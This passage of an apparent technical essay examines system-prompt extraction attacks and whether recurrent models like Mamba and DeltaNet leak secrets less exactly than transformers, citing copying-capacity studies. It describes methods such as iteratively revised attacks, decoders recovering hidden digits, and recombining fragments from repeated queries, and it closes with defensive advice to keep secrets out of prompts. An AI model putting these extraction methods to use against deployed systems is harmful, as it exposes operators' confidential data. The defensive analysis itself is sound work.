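A persistent attacker could still weaken the defense. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks over 90 rounds and selected the best ones by comparing the outputs with the real prompt. The leaked text scored about 0.67 for similarity in meaning to that prompt, close to the 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B under ordinary attacks with only a written instruction as protection. Most of the leaks from the revised attacks were paraphrases. A real attacker could not compare outputs with the prompt, so this result is closer to a worst case.

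All the models in these laboratory tests were transformers. A pure Mamba model has no attention weights to raise, so AREA would need a different training target for such a model.

### Why secrecy differs from priority

The garden-tool shop's rule about topics has to affect every answer, so it fails as soon as the model stops applying it. The discount code leaks only if someone can recover it from the model's output. The model's response to a customer who asks for the code therefore depends on both whether it still applies the secrecy rule and how well it has retained the code.

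| | Model applies the secrecy rule | Model does not apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model can reproduce the code | The code stays secret | The code leaks |
| Model cannot reproduce it | The code stays secret, but staff can't get it either | The model may give a wrong or partial code |

Poor memory of early text could therefore weaken a developer's rules and make word-for-word leaks less exact. This is an inference from how recurrent memory works, and no one has measured the effect in an extraction attack.

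A secret can also leak without the model stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) used decoders, programs that infer hidden digits from a model's other output. With the most revealing prompts, the decoders recovered a one-digit secret every time from six of eight models. For eight-digit secrets, they got at most 41% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance. A model that cannot recite a secret may therefore still reveal part of it if some trace of the secret affects its output.

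### Copying in transformers and state-space models

If recurrent models leak less exactly, they should also be worse at copying text they have just read. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying for any model with a fixed-size state. Suppose the model reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat them. If its state can take |S| different values,

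probability of an error ≥ 1 − |S| / D^L

The model's answer depends only on its state after reading the text, so a model with |S| possible states can give at most |S| different answers. It can therefore correctly copy at most |S| of the D^L possible texts of L tokens, where D is the vocabulary size. If the state holds fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits, the model fails on more than half of these texts.

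This limit does not apply to a transformer, because its stored keys and values grow with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long texts by finding where its last n tokens appeared before and outputting the token that followed them. The method can fail if the same n tokens appear twice with different continuations. For a random text of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and n = 2, that is 0.04%, although real prompts repeat phrases far more often.

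The proof shows only what a transformer can represent, so Jelassi and colleagues also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. In models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, accuracy on longer strings fell to zero almost immediately for Mamba and declined more gradually for the transformers.

They then tested Pythia and Mamba models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset. The smallest Pythia copied natural text better than the largest Mamba, even though Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers shuffled the words, the largest Mamba copied no 300-token string perfectly. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at looking up a number in a phone book when the book had at least 70 entries. Pythia did worse than Mamba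 at repeating one word, but that is a different skill from copying varied text.

This is good evidence that Mamba models copy less exactly after ordinary training. But the measure counts a copy with one wrong token as a complete failure, even though it would reveal nearly all of the text. An attacker who wants the shop's rules does not need a perfect copy, and the discount code is only a few tokens long.

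### How much Mamba's state can hold

The theorem explains little of Mamba's failure at these lengths. A fine-tuned version of Mamba-2.8b, xiuyul's *mamba-2.8b-zephyr*, has 64 layers and a width of 2,560. By default, according to EasyDeL's *mamba configuration*, each layer doubles that width to 5,120 channels and stores 16 numbers per channel. The whole state therefore holds

64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers

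At 16 bits each, that is about 84 million bits. A token from the model's vocabulary of 50,277 needs at most log₂ 50,277, or 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-token system prompt needs about 16,000 bits. The state has room for more than 5,000 such prompts, and a single layer for 84. By this count, the theorem rules out reliable copying only for random texts longer than about 5 million tokens.

The usable capacity is much smaller because stored items interfere with one another and the model must be able to read them back. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured this capacity in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* by training small recurrent models to memorize random pairs of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 33,000, simple linear attention recalled roughly one pair for every 36 numbers in its state.

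If that ratio held for Mamba-2.8b, one layer could store about 2,300 pairs, so a 1,000-token prompt would probably still fit. This estimate is rough because Mamba's update and the shape of its state are different. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses the model's dimensions to predict how many facts Mamba can recall, but the theory covers only a simplified version of the model. Capacity alone therefore does not prevent Mamba from copying a normal system prompt, and what the model has learned to store matters more.

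Jelassi and colleagues noted that large Mamba models had enough bits to hold the text, and attributed the gap to copying being easier for transformers to learn. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) supports this view. Mamba learned to copy much more readily when its training started from weights that let its layers imitate attention more easily.

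*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports a related problem in two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave the name to look up before the phone book, so the models had to store only one number, but accuracy still fell as the book grew longer. Adding one word to mark the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long books.

The marker worked by changing the step sizes. When Yarden and colleagues ran the unmarked version with the marked version's step sizes for the number's ten digits, accuracy rose almost to the marked level. Without the marker, information about which entry mattered emerged only after many of the layers that needed it had processed the digits. Marking the shop's rule as important might therefore help a Mamba model retain it, but a similar mark on the discount code could make the code easier to extract.

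### Copying in newer recurrent models

Newer recurrent layers have the same weakness after ordinary training, but special training can largely remove it. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared DeltaNet with a transformer, each with about 340 million parameters. They showed each model a passage twice in a row and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, no better than when it had not seen the passage before.

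After training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with a state of the same size, but its accuracy on unseen text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Another method mixed repeated sentences into ordinary training and gave more weight to tokens that depended on distant text. It improved recall with a much smaller loss in performance.

The copying test supplied the correct previous tokens at each step, so one error could not lead to others, as it can when a model under attack generates the whole text itself. Another test measured a model with Kimi Delta Attention both ways, asking for a number or phrase hidden in a longer text. The model predicted 91.9% of tokens correctly when given the correct previous tokens, but generated only 45.9% of complete answers correctly. The averages cover slightly different tasks, but the gap is consistent with the inference that recurrent models would leak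 many fragments and fewer exact copies.

Hybrids probably lose most of this accidental protection. In *M²RNN* (2026), a Gated DeltaNet model averaged 42.2 on retrieval tests, and its hybrid version averaged 51.4. All the hybrids beat the transformer baseline. Results from Afendulev and colleagues suggest that a secret might also stay readable in a hybrid's KV cache after the rule protecting it has stopped working.

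### What developers can do

A useful test would run the same extraction attacks on matched transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, and separately score exact copies, paraphrases and short secrets. Existing security tests include some hybrids, such as Nemotron-3-Nano in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). But comparing leak rates can't isolate the effect of architecture when the models' training also differs.

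A recurrent model's poor copying is not reliable protection for a secret prompt. An attacker can ask repeatedly and combine the fragments of the prompt that the model outputs, and a model that loses the secret may also lose the rules it needs. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for patterns across repeated queries, which could make such attacks harder.

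A system prompt should not contain anything that would do harm if disclosed. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the security organization OWASP, similarly advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control and to keep credentials out of it. The garden-tool shop could leave its rule about topics in the prompt, since a customer who reads it gains little. It should store the discount code in a separate system that checks a staff member's login and displays the code without sending it through the model.
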